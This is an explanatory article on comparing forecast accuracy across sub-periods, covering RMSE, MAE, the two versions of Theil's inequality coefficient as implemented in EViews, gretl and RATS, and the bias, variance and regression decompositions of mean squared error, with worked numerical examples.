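# Comparing forecast accuracy across sub-periods with RMSE, MAE and Theil's inequality coefficient

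## What do RMSE and MAE measure, and what is claimed when they are compared across periods?

Forecast evaluation means comparing forecasts, such as those of inflation, rainfall or electricity demand, with what happened. Forecasters summarize the errors as an average, most often the root mean squared error (RMSE) or the mean absolute error (MAE). A third measure, Theil's inequality coefficient, rescales the RMSE. Many studies compute these measures separately for different periods, such as the years before and after a financial crisis, and conclude that a model suits the period where its scores are lower. How well the scores support that conclusion depends on what they measure and what the forecaster means by "suits".

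### From forecasts to a record of errors

An out-of-sample forecast uses neither the outcome it predicts nor any other data from after the forecast date. This restriction matters because a flexible model can fit past data closely and still predict badly. In the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos describe the usual remedy of splitting the data into a training part for fitting the model and a test part for checking it. They warn that the model's errors on the training part, called residuals, do not reliably indicate the size of its true forecast errors.

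The horizon is the number of time steps between a forecast and the outcome it predicts. In monthly data, a March forecast of June inflation has a horizon of three. To get many forecasts from one series, a forecaster typically fits the model on data up to some date, makes a forecast, moves the date forward one step and repeats.

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Workshop slides from DHIS2, a health-data platform, define the error at horizon h as e(T+h) = y(T+h) − ŷ(T+h|T), where y is the outcome, ŷ the forecast and T the last date whose data the model could use. If a shop expected to sell 10 units and sold 8, the error is −2. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, in the textbook chapter *Error measures*, subtract the outcome from the forecast instead, so a forecast that is too high gives a positive error. RMSE and MAE are the same either way because they ignore the sign.

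Hyndman and Athanasopoulos use "error" to mean the unpredictable part of an observation, not a mistake. In practice, an error usually also includes some amount that a better forecaster would have avoided, and its value alone doesn't show how much of it was avoidable.

A sub-period is a part of the evaluation record over which a forecaster averages the errors separately. Splitting the record at a date changes which errors are averaged together, but not the forecasts or the errors.

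### Two averages of the same errors

In a plain average, positive and negative errors cancel. Both measures therefore remove the sign first, and they differ in how they do it. For n errors e₁, e₂, …, eₙ:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

RMSE = √MSE

The vertical bars mean "drop any minus sign". For a series in dollars, the mean squared error (MSE) is in what Kolassa and colleagues call "squared dollars". RMSE is the square root of MSE, so it has the same units as the series, as does MAE. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, notes that taking the root doesn't change the ranking of models. It does change how large a gap looks, since a model whose RMSE triples in a crisis has an MSE nine times as high.

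Suppose one model makes the errors 1, −1, 1, −1 and another makes the errors 0, 0, 0, 2. The squared errors add up to 4 in both cases, so both models have an MSE of 1 and an RMSE of 1. The absolute errors add up to 4 for the first model and 2 for the second, so the MAEs are 1 and 0.5. The models are equally accurate by RMSE, but the second is twice as accurate by MAE. The Economics Network's *Understanding the construction and interpretation of forecast evaluation statistics* includes a teaching exercise with the opposite case, in which two sets of forecasts have the same MAE but different MSEs. The set with a single error of size 7 has an MSE of 7.43, compared with 2.57 for the other.

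Because squaring gives large errors extra weight, one unusual month can decide which model has the lower RMSE. Kolassa and colleagues work through an example with ten months of demand that alternates between 10 and 12. One forecast is always 11, so it misses by 1 every month. The other alternates with demand but is always 0.5 too low, and it has the lower MAE and MSE. If one of the 10s becomes 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the alternating forecast still has the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8), but the flat forecast now has the lower MSE (9 against 11.25). RMSE ranks forecasts in the same order as MSE, so in a ten-month sub-period that one month would decide which forecast wins on RMSE.

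Something similar happened in the M-competition, a large contest between forecasting methods. Armstrong and Collopy recount in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* that Zellner called a Bayesian method the most accurate entry because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield then re-examined the data and showed that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little influence. Those five series dominated because of their large scale, but a few turbulent dates can have the same effect within a single series.

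### What the ratio of RMSE to MAE reveals

For any one set of errors,

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE.

*Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (Brassington, 2017) gives an identity in which RMSE² equals MAE² plus the variance of the absolute errors (their average squared distance from their mean). Because a variance cannot be negative, RMSE cannot fall below MAE, and the two are equal only when all errors have the same size. For n errors, RMSE also cannot exceed √n times MAE, because squaring the sum of the absolute errors gives the sum of their squares plus cross-products, none of which is negative. RMSE reaches this upper bound when only one error is nonzero. Of the two models with four errors each, the one with errors 1, −1, 1, −1 has the minimum ratio of RMSE to MAE, which is 1, and the one with errors 0, 0, 0, 2 has the maximum, which is √4, or 2.

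Real records fall in between. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE (√(π/2)). For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the ratio is about 1.41 (√2). The abstract of *Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022) recommends reporting the ratio because it helps to identify whether the errors come from a heavy-tailed distribution.

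A ratio above 1.25 can also come from combining periods whose errors differ in spread. Suppose half the errors come from a calm period, normal with a standard deviation of 1, and half from a turbulent one, normal with a standard deviation of 3. Each period alone has a ratio of 1.25, but the combined errors have an RMSE of 2.24 and an MAE of 1.60, a ratio of 1.40. A high ratio over a whole record is therefore a reason to check when the large errors occurred. A ratio well below 1.25 suggests errors of similar size. A steady bias is one common cause, because both measures approach the size of the bias when the bias is large, as Brassington shows. The ratio is less informative on a short record, since ratios of 1.15 or 1.35 are unremarkable with a dozen normal errors.

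Researchers have long disagreed about whether RMSE or MAE is the better summary. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, call RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error because it varies with the spread of error sizes and with √n as well as with MAE. The objection about spread is correct and follows from Brassington's identity. The objection about √n needs qualifying, because only the upper limit on RMSE for a given MAE grows with √n. If errors keep coming from the same distribution, RMSE settles down as n rises. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, defended RMSE against the 2005 paper, and Hodson considers the choice between the two measures a false one. He explains that, if errors are independent and share one distribution, the most likely model is the one with the lowest RMSE when that distribution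 is normal and the one with the lowest MAE when it is Laplacian. Hodson also reports that the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared error was optimal for normal errors, but let Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often did better in practice because real observations include outliers.

The assumption that the errors follow one distribution may not hold across sub-periods. People split records at crises because they think the errors behave differently on the two sides. *Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* warns that comparing two sets of errors by RMSE and MAE alone can lead to wrong conclusions when the sets have different types of distribution.

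### Why the two measures can pick different winners

RMSE and MAE also differ in which forecast minimises them. Suppose a forecaster knows that the outcome will be 0 with probability 2/3 and 10 with probability 1/3. For a forecast f between 0 and 10, the expected absolute error is (10 + f)/3, which is smallest at f = 0, the median. The expected squared error is (2f² + (10 − f)²)/3, which is smallest at f = 10/3, the mean.

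| Forecast | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 (the mean) | 4.71 | 4.44 |
| 0 (the median) | 5.77 | 3.33 |

Neither forecaster knows more than the other. They have answered different questions, and each wins under the measure that matches the answer.

The mean of the forecaster's distribution minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how far this can mislead by simulating a volatile asset value over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and forecasts the true mean every day, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The distribution is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean, so a forecast close to zero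 is often close to the outcome. If the statistician had forecast the median, the absolute error would have been 0.86. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either tell forecasters the measure in advance or ask them for a specific quantity, such as the mean.

Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, gives a recent example using a log-normal series, which has occasional high peaks. The best forecast is about 4.5 under MSE and about 2.5 under MAE. The post also considers a retail product that sells nothing on most days. Its median sales are zero, so the forecast that minimises MAE is always zero, which is useless to whoever orders the stock. Diebold and Shin (2016), in *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Error Distance*, still lean towards absolute error and suggest that forecasters pay more attention to medians and less to means.

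The mean and median coincide when the distribution is symmetric, so the choice between RMSE and MAE can matter in one sub-period but not in another. If one forecaster always gives the mean and another always gives the median, both forecast 5 in a calm sub-period where 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely, and their scores are identical. In a turbulent sub-period where 0, 0 and 10 are equally likely, the first has the lower RMSE and the second the lower MAE. Neither has changed method, so the difference does not show that turbulence exposed a weakness in either.

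RMSE and MAE can also rank two models differently when both aim at the same target. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) scores day-ahead forecasts for European power markets relative to a forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier. Moirai 2 is slightly ahead of Sundial on MAE (0.604 to 0.622), but Sundial is ahead on RMSE (0.635 to 0.643). Both models report medians, so the more likely explanation for the change in ranking is that Moirai 2 made relatively more of the large errors. The gaps are too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

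*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study, finds only small discrepancies between measures in the average ranking of methods. In *QuitoBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, the same model ranks first overall under both MAE and MSE. But the model with the lowest MAE also has the lowest MSE in only 54.4% of the benchmark's 232,200 individual evaluations, so averaging over many series hides a good deal of disagreement. One model's score on one series in one sub-period is more like an individual evaluation than an overall average, so the measures are likely to conflict fairly often when a study splits its record into sub-periods.

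### The usual table of results

Forecasters normally present these scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each measure. *Forecast Evaluation*, a page in the manual for the econometrics program EViews, gives a typical example. It scores five models of monthly electricity demand in England and Wales, and five ways of averaging their forecasts, over the twelve months of 2013. The columns are RMSE, MAE, the mean absolute percentage error and Theil's coefficient, and the program shades the best forecast in each. One of the averaging methods has the lowest value in all four columns. The shading doesn't show how large the lead is, and each number summarises only twelve errors.

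A sub-period study prints such a block once for each period. With invented scores for two models, the result might look like this:

| Model | RMSE, calm | MAE, calm | RMSE, crisis | MAE, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Reporting the periods separately is useful because a single RMSE for the whole record would mostly reflect the crisis. Suppose the calm period lasted 36 months and the crisis 12. Model A's MSE over all 48 months is then (36 × 1 + 12 × 9)/48 = 3, and its RMSE is 1.73. The crisis accounts for a quarter of the months, but three quarters of the squared error and a little under half of the absolute error. However, readers use a table like this to make at least three different claims, often without noticing which one they are making.

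### Three claims that readers draw from the table

The most modest claim is that model A's errors were smaller in the calm period. An RMSE of 1.0 against 3.0 shows this for those 48 months, provided the two figures use the same units and horizon and neither period leaves out inconvenient dates. To claim that A's errors tend to be smaller in calm periods, a forecaster generally also has to show that the gap is larger than chance would produce with so few months.

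A stronger claim is that model A did better in the calm period relative to what was achievable. Checking this requires the RMSE of the best possible forecaster in each period, which the table does not contain. Suppose that this minimum was 0.8 in the calm period and 2.5 in the crisis. Model A's RMSE was then 25% above the minimum in the calm period and 20% above it in the crisis, so by this standard the model did slightly better in the crisis, even though its RMSE was three times as large.

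Outside invented examples, nobody knows the lowest achievable error exactly, but it clearly changes. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (2022) explains that even an ideal forecast of counts, such as daily sales, has larger absolute errors at higher levels. For a count that follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, the variance equals the mean. A forecaster who knows that a shop will average 4 sales a day still has an RMSE of 2, and one who knows it will average 100 has an RMSE of 10. According to the paper, calling an error "good" or "unacceptable" is meaningless without specifying the scale and the ideally achievable distribution.

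Since the minimum is unavailable, forecasters usually substitute a benchmark, a simple reference forecast that they score on the same dates. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) shows how a benchmark can change the interpretation of a low MAE. A "council" of AI advisers made forecasts for a set of financial assets, with an MAE of 15.15 percentage points. On the quarter of forecasts with the lowest historical volatility, its MAE was 7.97, but a forecast of no change scored 8.00 on the same cases. The difference of 0.03 in the council's favour has an interval from 0.43 better to 0.37 worse. The council's errors were therefore about half as large in the low-volatility cases, with no sign that it forecast better than a rule requiring no skill. The study selected assets rather than dates, but the same reasoning applies to a calm sub-period.

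The claim that model A suits calm periods and model B suits crises is about a difference between models, so a study of a single model cannot support it, however far apart its scores in the two periods are. The claim requires both models' errors on the same dates, and A's advantage over B must change from one period to the other. Statisticians call such a change a model-by-period interaction. An interaction can also occur when A is more accurate in both periods, by a wide margin in calm months and a narrow one in the crisis, but that would give no reason to use B.

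In the invented table, the RMSE columns seem to support the claim, because A's RMSE is 0.2 lower in the calm period and B's is 0.2 lower in the crisis. The MAE columns do not, because A's MAE is lower in both periods. B's RMSE advantage in the crisis must come from avoiding a few very large errors, and with twelve months those could fall on just one or two dates. Formal tests can check whether the change in advantage is larger than chance would explain. Even a clear result would describe only this calm period and this crisis. "Suits" normally implies that the pattern will return, and to support that, the forecaster needs to see the same switch in calm periods and crises that were not used to identify it.

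## What is Theil's inequality coefficient, and why do two statistics share the name?

RMSE and MAE are in the units of the series, so an RMSE of 40 may be small for a stock index but very large for an inflation rate. The Dutch economist Henri Theil proposed a unit-free measure in 1958 and a different one in 1966, and called both U. Signorell, in *Theil's U Index of Inequality*, a help page for the statistical language R, attributes some of the later confusion to the shared symbol. Many forecasters now write U1 for the 1958 measure and U2 for the 1966 one. Readers need to know which one a table reports, because 0.9 is close to the worst possible U1, but a U2 of 0.9 means an RMSE 10% below that of a no-change forecast.

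### Two formulas from one economist

For outcomes y and forecasts f on the same dates,

U1 = RMSE / (√(mean of y²) + √(mean of f²)).

The denominator adds the root mean square of the outcomes, which measures their typical distance from zero, to that of the forecasts. U1 is 0 for a perfect forecast, and it cannot exceed 1 because the root mean square of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two root mean squares. It equals 1 when the forecasts are proportional to the outcomes but have the opposite sign, or when either all the forecasts or all the outcomes are zero.

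The 1966 formula uses changes. If A is the actual change from the last observed value and P is the predicted change,

U2 = √(mean of (P − A)²) / √(mean of A²).

The last observed value cancels out of P − A, so the numerator is the ordinary RMSE. A no-change forecast has P = 0 on every date, so the denominator is the RMSE of that forecast. U2 is therefore 1 when a forecast is as accurate as the no-change forecast, and it has no upper limit.

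Theil had used a no-change forecast as a benchmark before 1966. Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, compared 134 predicted percentage changes in Dutch economic variables with the actual changes. The same paper measures a policy-maker's loss from a bad forecast on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 0 and assuming no change scores 1. For a single variable, this measure has the same form as U2 squared calculated for one date.

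"Change" can mean a difference or a percentage, and this gives U2 two versions. The usual one takes differences. The relative-change version divides each error, and each actual change, by the last observed value before squaring:

relative U2 = √(mean of ((f − y)/y₋₁)²) / √(mean of ((y − y₋₁)/y₋₁)²),

where y₋₁ is the last observed value.

The compact formula with A² in the denominator is also easy to misapply. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County give this formula and describe the denominator as the RMSE of a no-change forecast, which is correct only if A stands for changes. If a student enters the levels of a stock index near 4,000, the denominator becomes the RMSE of forecasting zero every day. An RMSE of 40 then gives a "U" of 0.01, however well the no-change forecast did.

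### Which version textbooks and programs report

The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* notes that the textbook by Pindyck and Rubinfeld (1997) presents only U1, while the one by Makridakis and colleagues (1998) discusses only U2. A student who has used only one of these textbooks may not know that the other statistic exists.

Software also uses the name inconsistently. The "Theil Inequality Coefficient" in EViews' *Forecast Basics* is U1, which lies between 0 and 1. The econometrics program gretl prints the relative-change version of U2 for time series and U1 for other data. RATS, another econometrics program, prints three versions, which Estima's *UFOREERRORS Procedure* lists as "Theil's U", "Theil's Relative U" and "Theil Inequality Measure". Oracle's *Theil's U*, a page for users of its Crystal Ball software, describes a comparison with a naive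 forecast, so its U belongs to the U2 family. For Python, macroforecast's *theil_u1* dates U1 to 1966. The title of its companion page, *theil_u2*, calls U2 a ratio of MSEs, although the formula on the page takes the square root.

Some forecasters leave out the square root. The Czech Ministry of Finance's *Evaluation of the MoF's forecast history* defines "Theil's inequality coefficient" as the forecast's mean squared error divided by that of a naive forecast. The ministry's 15-month-ahead forecasts of real GDP growth for 2001–2012 score 0.57, which corresponds to a U2 of about 0.75. A value below 1 means the forecast beat the naive one under either definition, but leaving out the root makes the improvement look larger.

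Choosing a version can reverse the verdict on a forecast. Kristian, in *Forecast evaluation statistics*, asked on the EViews user forum which formulas the program used, and a member of staff eventually posted the relative-change version of U2. Another user, Sergio, could not reproduce the program's output and posted twelve months of outcomes and forecasts. Applying each definition to those numbers gives:

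| Definition | Value |
|---|---|
| U1 | 0.08 |
| U2 from differences | 1.17 |
| U2 squared (ratio of MSEs) | 1.37 |
| U2 from relative changes, 12 months | 0.94 |
| U2 as EViews prints it | 0.97 |

The forecast is 17% worse than a no-change forecast if U2 uses differences but 6% better if it uses relative changes, because the two versions weight the months differently. The series halved in the last month, from 1.24 to 0.62, and that month accounts for 38% of the no-change forecast's squared error in differences but 60% in relative terms. The forecaster's largest miss came in May, when the series was high, so it counts for less when errors are divided by the previous value.

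EViews printed 0.97 instead of 0.94 because it leaves out the first month. The staff member explained that the program uses a date only if the outcome and the forecast are also available for the previous date. Losing one month hardly matters in a long record, but it is a twelfth of a one-year sub-period, and often the month closest to the event that defines the split.

The forecast horizon can also differ between the numerator and the denominator. In an example from the gretl guide, a model that forecasts US unemployment for each quarter of 1999 from data ending in 1998 has a U2 of 0.87. The no-change forecast in the denominator uses the actual rate from the quarter before each outcome, which the model did not have. A fair benchmark would have repeated the last 1998 value for all four quarters. The THEIL instruction in RATS avoids this problem because, according to Estima, it computes a separate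 U for each forecast step.

### When Theil's coefficient adds nothing to RMSE

Within one sub-period, the usual U2 always ranks models in the same order as RMSE, because it divides each model's RMSE by that of the no-change forecast on the same dates. If model A has a U2 of 0.8 and model B a U2 of 1.0, A's RMSE is 20% lower than B's. If a table already shows that A has the lower RMSE, its lower U2 is not further evidence that A is more accurate than B. U2 does show how each model compares with the no-change forecast, but its value can also change between sub-periods because the no-change forecast gets better or worse.

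The relative-change version can rank forecasts differently from RMSE. Suppose the last observed value is 1 on one date and 10 on another. Model A misses by 0.5 and then by 1, and model B misses by 0.2 and then by 1.5. A has the lower RMSE, 0.79 against 1.07. After division by the last observed values, A's errors are 0.5 and 0.1 and B's are 0.2 and 0.15, so B has the lower relative U2. In *Forecast evaluation output*, Maglin (2018) asked why the two statistics ranked about 50 GDP forecasts differently. EViews staff replied that, under the program's definition, the rankings don't have to agree.

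Dividing by the last observed value also fails when that value is zero, and a value close to zero can dominate the whole score. Allin (2011), replying on a gretl mailing list, confirmed that the program's U2 is undefined for a series containing zeros, but did not consider adding U1 a high priority. Ten years later, in a message Juan (2021) quoted on the developers' list, Sven Schreiber argued that U1 was different, not simply inferior, and pointed out that it still works when some values are zero. This is an advantage over the relative-change version of U2, but the usual U2 also works with zeros unless the series never changes.

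U1 can also rank models differently from RMSE, because its denominator contains the forecasts and so differs from model to model. A forecaster can lower U1 by reducing the errors or by making the forecasts larger.

The Economics Network credits Bliemel (1973) and Granger and Newbold (1973) with pointing out the limitations of U1. One of these is that when every forecast is zero, U1 is 1 whether the outcomes were close to zero or far from it, because the errors equal the outcomes and so the numerator equals the denominator. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, summarises Granger and Newbold's broader objection that U1 does not always rise when squared error rises, as a good criterion should.

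The Economics Network's worked example shows how badly the ranking can go wrong. The outcome alternates between −1 and 1 for ten periods. One forecast is zero until the last period, when it is slightly above zero. The other is always three times the outcome, so it has the right sign but misses by 2. The near-zero forecast has the smaller error in all ten periods.

| | Near-zero forecast | Tripled forecast |
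|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.98 | 4.00 |
| U2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| U1 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

By U1, the forecast that is worse on every date looks almost twice as good.

### Why exaggerated forecasts can have a lower U1

The same bias affects ordinary forecasts, not just this extreme example. Suppose the outcome is s + e, where the forecaster knows s in advance and e is unpredictable noise. Both have a mean of zero, and they are uncorrelated. The variance of s is 1 and the variance of e is r. The forecast is k·s, so the forecaster reports s unchanged when k = 1, understates it when k is smaller, and exaggerates it when k is larger.

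The error is (1 − k)s + e, which gives

MSE = (1 − k)² + r.

This is lowest at k = 1, whatever the amount of noise. For U1, write q = √(1 + r) for the root mean square of the outcomes. The root mean square of the forecasts is k, so

U1² = ((1 − k)² + r) / (q + k)².

The numerator equals (q + k)² − 2k(1 + q), and therefore

U1² = 1 − 2(1 + q) × k / (q + k)².

U1 is lowest where k/(q + k)² is highest. That fraction rises until k = q = √(1 + r) and falls afterwards. The forecaster therefore minimizes U1 by exaggerating s until the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, which include both s and the noise.

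With r = 3, reporting s unchanged gives an RMSE of 1.73 and a U1 of 0.577. Reporting 2s raises the RMSE to 2.00 but lowers U1 to 0.500. Reporting 4s raises the RMSE to 3.46, twice its original value, while U1 returns to 0.577.

The value of k that minimises U1 depends on r, which complicates comparisons between sub-periods. Suppose model A's forecast is always s and model B's is always 2s, and that r is 0.25 in a calm period and 3 in a turbulent one.

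| | RMSE, calm | U1, calm | RMSE, turbulent | U1, turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (k = 1) | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Model B (k = 2) | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

A has the lower U1 in the calm period and B in the turbulent one, but A has the lower RMSE in both. Neither model changed its behaviour between periods. The U1 ranking reverses because the amount of exaggeration that minimises U1 rises with turbulence. For these two models, it reverses at r = 1, when half the variance of the outcome is noise. Many economic and financial series are noisier than that, so this could easily happen in a real study.

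### How the level of the series changes U1

The EViews manual calls the Theil coefficient "scale invariant". Multiplying the data by a constant does leave U1 unchanged, so it is the same in dollars and in cents. But adding a constant changes U1, because the root mean squares in the denominator depend on where the scale's zero is. If temperatures stay close to 10°C and a forecast has an RMSE of 2 degrees, U1 is about 0.1. In kelvin, the same temperatures are close to 283, so the same RMSE gives a U1 of about 0.0035.

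Financial forecasters meet the same problem when they choose between prices and returns (percentage changes in price). For an index near 4,000, a forecast with an RMSE of 40 has a U1 of about 40/8,000, or 0.005, which looks almost perfect. An error of 40 points is 1% of the index, so the RMSE for returns is about 1%. If daily returns have a root mean square of 1% and the forecasts of them a root mean square of only 0.05%, the U1 for returns is about 1/1.05, or 0.95. The forecaster has the same skill in both cases and does hardly better than assuming the index will not move.

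The RATS manual gives an example of a poor forecast with a low U1. A regression model misses the three-month Treasury bill rate by an average of 2.47 percentage points over 14 months, always in the same direction. Its U1 is only 0.19 because both the rate and the forecasts are well above zero. Estima reports a "Theil's U" of 9.03 for the same forecasts and concludes that the model is very poor. The 9.03 is suspect because the sample code supplies the forecasts where the program expects the actual values, so the benchmark is based on changes in the forecasts. This swap doesn't affect U1, which is the same in either order.

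Sub-periods often differ in level, which changes U1 even when RMSE stays the same. If an index averages 2,000 in one period and 4,000 in the next, and a model has an RMSE of 40 in both, its U1 falls from about 0.010 to 0.005. If inflation runs near 8% in one period and near 2% in another, an RMSE of half a percentage point gives a U1 of about 0.03 in the first and 0.12 in the second, so the model seems four times as accurate in the first. A forecaster who cares about error relative to the level should say so, since a lower U1 will otherwise look like evidence of skill.

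For returns the problem is almost the reverse, because any forecast close to zero gives a U1 close to 1. Suppose the RMSE and the root mean square of returns are both 1% in a calm period and both 3% in a crisis, while forecasts stay around 0.05%. U1 is then 0.95 in the calm period and 0.98 in the crisis, although the errors have tripled. Neither value is much help in judging the model.

### Splitting the squared error into parts

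*Some Comments on the Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Granger and Newbold, 1973; reprinted in Granger's collected papers, 2001) criticizes most evaluation techniques for only ranking forecasts. It also considers whether the forecaster could change the procedure to forecast better. Programs that print Theil's coefficient often also divide the MSE into three proportions, which address this question.

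There are two ways to make the division. Write ȳ and f̄ for the means of the outcomes and forecasts, σy and σf for their standard deviations, and ρ for their correlation. EViews uses

MSE = (f̄ − ȳ)² + (σf − σy)² + 2(1 − ρ)σfσy.

Dividing each term by the MSE gives the bias, variance and covariance proportions, which add up to 1. The bias proportion is large when the forecasts are too high or too low on average, and the variance proportion is large when they vary much more or much less than the outcomes. The covariance proportion is the rest, which the EViews manual describes as unsystematic. According to the manual, a good forecast should have small bias and variance proportions.

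The alternative, which gretl prints and attributes to Theil's 1966 book, is

MSE = (f̄ − ȳ)² + (σf − ρσy)² + (1 − ρ²)σy².

The bias proportion is the same, and the other two terms give the regression and disturbance proportions. Both depend on the straight line that best predicts the outcomes from the forecasts. The regression proportion is zero if the line's slope is 1. If the slope is below 1, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, and shrinking the forecasts towards their mean would have reduced the error. The disturbance proportion is the share of the MSE that would remain after using the line to correct the forecasts.

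Granger and Newbold preferred the regression and disturbance proportions because an ideal forecast should not vary as much as the outcome. It leaves out the noise, so its standard deviation is lower. The model with r = 3 shows what follows:

| | Best forecast (k = 1) | Exaggerated forecast (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 3 | 4 |
| Bias proportion | 0% | 0% |
| Variance proportion | 33% | 0% |
| Covariance proportion | 67% | 100% |
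| Regression proportion | 0% | 25% |
| Disturbance proportion | 100% | 75% |

A forecaster who followed the EViews advice would think the exaggerated forecast flawless and try to fix the best forecast. The variance proportion is zero when forecasts vary as much as outcomes, and in this model U1 is also lowest at that point. In the calm period with r = 0.25, the best forecast has a variance proportion of only 6%, so the proportion can rise to 33% in turbulence with no change in the quality of the forecasting.

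The covariance proportion can also count a systematic error as unsystematic. As an exercise, the Economics Network suggests reversing the sign of its tripled forecast, which makes it always −3 times the outcome. Multiplying this forecast by −1/3 would make it perfect, yet its covariance proportion is 75%. Its regression proportion is 100%, which correctly shows that a straight-line correction would remove the whole error.

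Theil's Dutch data show how easily low variability in forecasts can be misread. The predicted changes averaged about 70% of the actual changes, and Theil called this a bias towards underestimation. But an ideal forecaster could have produced the same pattern. In the model above, a line that predicts the best forecast from the outcome has a slope of 1/(1 + r), which is always below 1 and equals 0.7 when r is 0.43. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, instead predict the outcomes from the forecasts, because the forecasts are available first, and the ideal slope is then 1.

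Their results for business forecasts of US national product in 1953–63 also show why proportions alone can mislead. The residual component (their name for the disturbance part) was 55% of the MSE in forecast set E and 41% in set G, but the RMSE was 16.7 billion dollars for E and 7.9 billion for G. Multiplying the proportions by the MSEs gives residual components of about 154 for E and 25 for G, in squared billions of dollars.

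Comparing sub-periods also requires multiplying the bias proportion by the MSE. If the MSE is 1 in a calm period and 10 in a crisis, and the bias proportion falls from 50% to 20%, the squared bias rises from 0.5 to 2. The mean error has doubled in size even though bias accounts for a smaller share of the MSE. Combining periods can hide bias altogether. The Czech ministry overestimated real GDP growth on average in 1995–2000 and 2007–2012, and slightly underestimated it in 2001–2006. These errors partly cancel in the average for the whole record, so separate bias figures are more informative here than a single one.

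Short sub-periods make the proportions unreliable. Mincer and Zarnowitz warn that even a forecast with no systematic error will show some bias and some departure from a slope of 1 in a sample, so the forecaster needs a significance test. If the errors are independent, normal, centred on zero and unrelated to the forecasts, the bias and regression proportions together average 2/n for n observations. For twelve months that is 17%, and in one case in twenty the total exceeds 45%. With four observations, as in the gretl unemployment example, every total between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

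With enough data, the bias and regression proportions can show that a model was systematically wrong in a particular sub-period. The correction they imply uses outcomes from that same period, so it may not have been available to the forecaster at the time. The disturbance proportion is harder to interpret, because a forecaster who only ever predicts the correct mean has a disturbance proportion of 100%, and so does one who predicts everything predictable. If the disturbance part of the MSE is larger in a crisis, the series may have become noisier or the model may have missed changes that a better one would have predicted, and the decomposition doesn't show which.

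## What can change a model's errors between periods when the model is no better or worse?

A model's RMSE can triple in a crisis even if its forecasts stay just as close to the best forecasts anyone could have made. The series may have become harder to predict, or its values may have grown. Errors can also change because the forecaster had more data in one period than in the other, or scored the forecasts under different rules.

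### Errors that no forecaster could avoid

Write the outcome as y = m + u. Here m is the mean of the outcome given everything known on the forecast date, which is the best forecast under squared error, and u is the part nobody could predict. If a model forecasts f, its error is

y − f = u + (m − f).

Squaring the error gives u², (m − f)² and the cross-product 2u(m − f). The cross-product averages zero because the forecaster chose f before u occurred, and u has a mean of zero whatever was known at the time. Therefore

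expected squared error = σ² + expected (m − f)²,

where σ² is the variance of u. The model affects only the second term, its squared distance from the best possible forecast.

Suppose a model's forecast is always half a unit away from the best forecast, so the squared distance is 0.25. The unpredictable part of the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 in a calm period and 3 in a turbulent one.

| | Calm | Turbulent |
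|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable variance | 1 | 9 |
| Squared distance from the best forecast | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model's MSE | 1.25 | 9.25 |
| Model's RMSE | 1.12 | 3.04 |
| Best possible RMSE | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The model's RMSE almost triples, but even a perfect model would have an RMSE of 3.00 in the turbulent period. A much worse model, with a squared distance of 4, would have an RMSE of 2.24 in the calm period, which is lower than the perfect model's in the turbulent period.

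Whether the model did equally well in both periods depends on how one measures its excess error. Its MSE is 0.25 above the minimum in each period, so by that measure it did equally well. Its RMSE is 12% above the minimum in the calm period and 1% above it in the turbulent one, which makes the model look better in the turbulent period. The absolute gap in RMSE is also smaller in the turbulent period (0.04 against 0.12), because the same difference in MSE produces a smaller difference in square roots when the MSE is larger. If the loss from an error grows with its square, the avoidable loss is the same in both periods. The percentage describes how close the model came to the minimum, but it makes almost any model look good when the noise is large.

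MAE can't be split so simply, but noise affects it in a similar way. If the unpredictable part is normally distributed, missing the best forecast by half a unit adds 0.10 to MAE in the calm period but only 0.03 in the turbulent one. Surprises in the turbulent period are often large, and a miss in the same direction as a large surprise makes the error smaller.

In practice, forecasters can't work out the two parts from the score alone. An RMSE of 3.04 could also come from an unpredictable variance of 1 and a squared distance of 8.25. The model would then be very poor, and a better one could cut its RMSE by two thirds.

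How much of the variance is unpredictable also depends on what information the forecaster could use. Someone who forecasts electricity demand with a weather forecast faces less unpredictable variance than someone who has only past demand. If weather forecasts improve between two periods and a model doesn't use them, its RMSE may stay the same while its forecasts fall further short of the best possible ones, so equal scores don't prove equal quality either.

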